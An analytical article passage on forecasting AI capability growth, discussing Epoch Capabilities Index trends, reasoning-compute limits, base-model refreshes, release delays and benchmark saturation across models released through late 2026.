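A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 data best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, unlike the conditions under which developers have recently trained them. That may be why newer models have no special advantage on it. The data also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed a real change in the trend.

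The three metrics that accelerated draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked and where developers have chosen to improve their models. Epoch AI warned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

Later evidence on this point is mixed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it never explicitly trained the model for some of the robot tasks it can now do. That looks like a gain well beyond the trained subjects, though a simulator can also check the result of a robot's movements. However, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game in July and found that models struggled to learn from their own earlier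 attempts.

#### When the acceleration began

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. At the faster rate, the time horizon doubles every five months instead of every seven.

The October date fits the release of o1-preview in September, but the April date is five months too early. This may be because a line with a single bend has to start rising before a sudden jump to pass through it, or because something else was already improving models by the spring of 2024. A forecaster who attributes the whole acceleration to reasoning models is relying on a rough coincidence of dates.

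### The slowdown that did not appear in 2026

In May 2025, Epoch AI expected the compute used for reasoning training to catch up with that of the largest training runs by 2026, after which it could grow only about fourfold a year. If that had happened, and reasoning compute were the only source of progress, the ECI trend would have slowed from 14 points a year to roughly 3, because fourfold growth is only 0.6 factors of ten a year instead of 3.

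Scores have not sped up to match the faster releases. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimated that they had risen by 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 13 to 18. The September 2026 figure of 14 is within that range. The record score rose at 12.6 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro, a period covering almost all of 2025, and at 15 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

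No model set a new record for the next 12 weeks. At the end of August, the trend line was at 165 and the best model was still at 162.5. Someone who checked the forecast that week, a few days before GPT-6 Astra came out, could have reported the first sign of a slowdown.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Astra a score of 169 and Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, a score of 174. The September trend line predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the line. Epoch AI changed its scoring method in the meantime, but the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average.

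Bogaart and colleagues wrote that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but that Fable's score was a single data point. Within days, the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI. This second result makes it less likely that Fable's score was a fluke. It is weaker evidence of a faster trend, because the two models were released in the same month and so show capability at only one point in time.

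### Why progress kept its pace

Reasoning compute may not have reached its limit yet. Developers don't publish figures for it, so outsiders can't check the forecast directly. DeepSeek's later figures suggest that it started lower than Epoch AI assumed. If the largest developers also increased it a little more slowly than tenfold every four months, they could still have been catching up at the end of 2026.

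xAI is an interesting exception because it claimed to have reached the limit as early as July 2025, with Grok 4. In Epoch AI's September table Grok 4 scores 146.9, practically the same as o3, and Grok 4.6 scores 156.2 in August 2026. That is 8 points a year, well below the 14 of the frontier as a whole and the kind of slowdown that Epoch AI's argument would lead one to expect. It is the record of one company, though, and xAI may have fallen behind for reasons that have nothing to do with compute. Grok 4's score also suggests that a very large amount of reinforcement learning is not enough for a lead.

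New base models are another likely reason, because a better base raises the ceiling for reasoning training. Astra probably had a new base, but there is no comparable evidence for Fable 5.2, the other model well above the trend. Zvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's safety report describes the model's training in essentially the same terms as earlier reports.

Part of the gain could come from longer answers. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model wrote 275 million tokens on a standard set of tests, while the median model wrote 73 million. Each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54. The model was the most expensive of the 73 compared, even though Anthropic had lowered its price per token. A benchmark score reached this way overstates what a customer with an ordinary budget will get.

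Longer answers can't explain all of the recent gains in capability. GPT-6 Astra beat the previous record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by more than 6 points, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it used fewer tokens than any other model in the firm's index of programming agents. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on the firm's main index at about 40% of Fable's cost per task.

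The remaining explanations are better methods and better problems, which Epoch AI named in 2025 as a reason its compute forecast might not apply to abilities. METR's study of Anthropic supports this, since it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's recent acceleration. Most plausibly, new base models and better methods became the main sources of progress as reasoning compute became harder to multiply. No public data shows how much each contributed. The main lesson for forecasters is that an argument about the limits of one input was a poor guide to total progress, because developers moved their effort to other inputs.

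### How forecasters responded

o3 impressed researchers at the end of 2024, but it moved the forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can) only a little. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay from January 2025, recorded the changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the date for "strong AGI" came forward by a year, to the middle of 2031. It had already moved back and forth between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023. On Manifold, a prediction market, the date also came forward by a year, from 2030 to 2029, and that market had been fluctuating too. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* suggests that forecasters may have partly expected the new method, because written reasoning was not a new idea.

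A small change was defensible at the time, because the short interval between o1 and o3 was one observation and the argument that cheap increases in compute would soon run out was already public. But the faster trend lasted longer than that argument implied. On the ECI alone, a forecaster in January 2025 who expected the old rate of 6 points a year to continue from o1's score would have predicted about 154 for November 2026, 20 points too low.

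Later forecasters have mostly used evidence other than release intervals. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, relies on time horizons, how much AI speeds up programming, and the revenue of AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts it surveyed had been too cautious in their forecasts of benchmark results.

Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI", an easier standard than strong AGI, even moved later between 2025 and July 2026, while OpenAI released six flagships after GPT-5. These facts are compatible because a question of this kind resolves only when one system meets every condition on a list. Progress on most of the conditions doesn't bring the date closer if systems are still far from meeting one of them.

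By November 2026 some observers had become much more alarmed. Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not. He was worried about capabilities and the speed of research, and his worry had little to do with the number of new models that month.

### Rules for a forecast

The safest way to forecast from past releases is to extrapolate by date and ignore version numbers, because the gain from one version to the next varies. GPT-5.1 brought no measurable gain over GPT-5 on the ECI, while GPT-6.2 Astra gained about 5 points over GPT-6 Astra. Continuing Epoch AI's September trend line gives a score of about 182 for November 2027. Starting instead from Fable 5.2's score of 174 gives 188 if scores rise by 14 points a year, or 202 if the rate has doubled to 28. The forecast therefore depends more on whether the rate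 has changed than on whether Fable 5.2 was unusually good. Forecasters will need several more months of records to determine whether the rate has changed.

#### Refreshes and new bases

A forecaster should model refreshes and new bases separately where the data allows. DeepSeek is the best example, because it usually says which base model a release is built on. The scores again come from Epoch AI's September table.

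| Model | Type | ECI | Gain over the previous row | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | New base | 133.1 | – | – |
| R1 | Refresh | 139.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
| R1-0528 | Refresh | 142.0 | 2.3 | 128 |
| V3.2 | Refreshes and continued pretraining | 146.5 | 4.5 | 187 |
| V4-Pro (preview) | New base | 149.2 | 2.8 | 144 |
| V4-Pro-0813 | Probably a refresh | 155.2 | 5.9 | 111 |

V4's new base seems to have brought little at first, but the next release gained twice as much in less time. R1 had also gained a lot within a month of V3, and DeepSeek then needed more than ten months to gain that much again. In both cases progress was fastest soon after a new base, so judging the base only by its first release would have underestimated its value, and extrapolating from the refresh that followed would have overestimated later progress.

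There are only two such cases, and each has another explanation. R1 introduced a new method. The first V4-Pro was a preview, and DeepSeek may not have finished post-training the model.

The two kinds of release can still go into one simple calculation:

yearly rate = yearly gain from refreshes + gain from a new base / years between new bases

Suppose that refreshes add 8 points a year and that each new base eventually adds another 8 points. With a new base every 16 months, the total is 14 points a year. If a chip shortage lengthens the interval to two years, the total falls to 12. The delay would be hard to detect from release dates, because the refreshes would still appear on schedule.

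Outsiders don't know when most developers changed their base models. OpenAI made its own changes somewhat easier to track in November 2026, when it published how the *perplexity* of its base models had fallen over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A base model's perplexity reflects pretraining alone, because post-training comes later. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI called on other developers to publish the same data and proposed it as a way to measure and control the pace of progress. If they do, forecasters will be able to separate the pretraining and post-training trends for more companies than DeepSeek.

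#### The delay before release

Public scores describe models that developers finished some time ago. When METR studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the company already had a newer model than Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. Zvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released version. He judged the newer model and Mythos 5.2 reasonably close in ability, so the gap was probably small in this case.

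Gwern saw o1 mainly as a source of training data for its successor, and suggested in a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* that outsiders might never see the intermediate models.

A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it does not change the slope of the trend. If scores rise 14 points a year and developers always wait three months, the public score is always about 3.5 points too low. But if a company cuts its testing from six months to three within a year, the public score rises by 17.5 points that year instead of 14, overstating the underlying progress. A pause for safety work, such as those OpenAI made in 2026, has the opposite effect and can look like a technical slowdown. Forecasters should therefore record when a model finished training wherever a developer discloses it.

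#### Benchmarks that fall behind

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that AI capability is outpacing the benchmarks designed to measure it. The best models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in one year.

The ECI partly avoids this problem by adding harder tests as the old ones become too easy, but the newest scores are the least certain. Epoch AI's 90% interval is about 3 points wide for o3 and more than 6 points wide for Claude Fable 5, probably because few tests are still hard enough to separate the best models. Scores also change after publication. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the table behind Epoch AI's earlier analysis, but GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the September table. The gain between two models is therefore best calculated from scores in the same edition.

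The newer scoring method makes the uncertainty easier to use because it gives the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. The first comparison is too uncertain to support a claim about progress.

Even an accurate score may not match what users notice. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* found the record-holder no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but clearly better on long or difficult tasks. His *AI #197* called GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. These are one user's impressions, but a forecast about jobs or products needs evidence from that kind of work, because faster gains on the ECI may carry over to it late or only in part.
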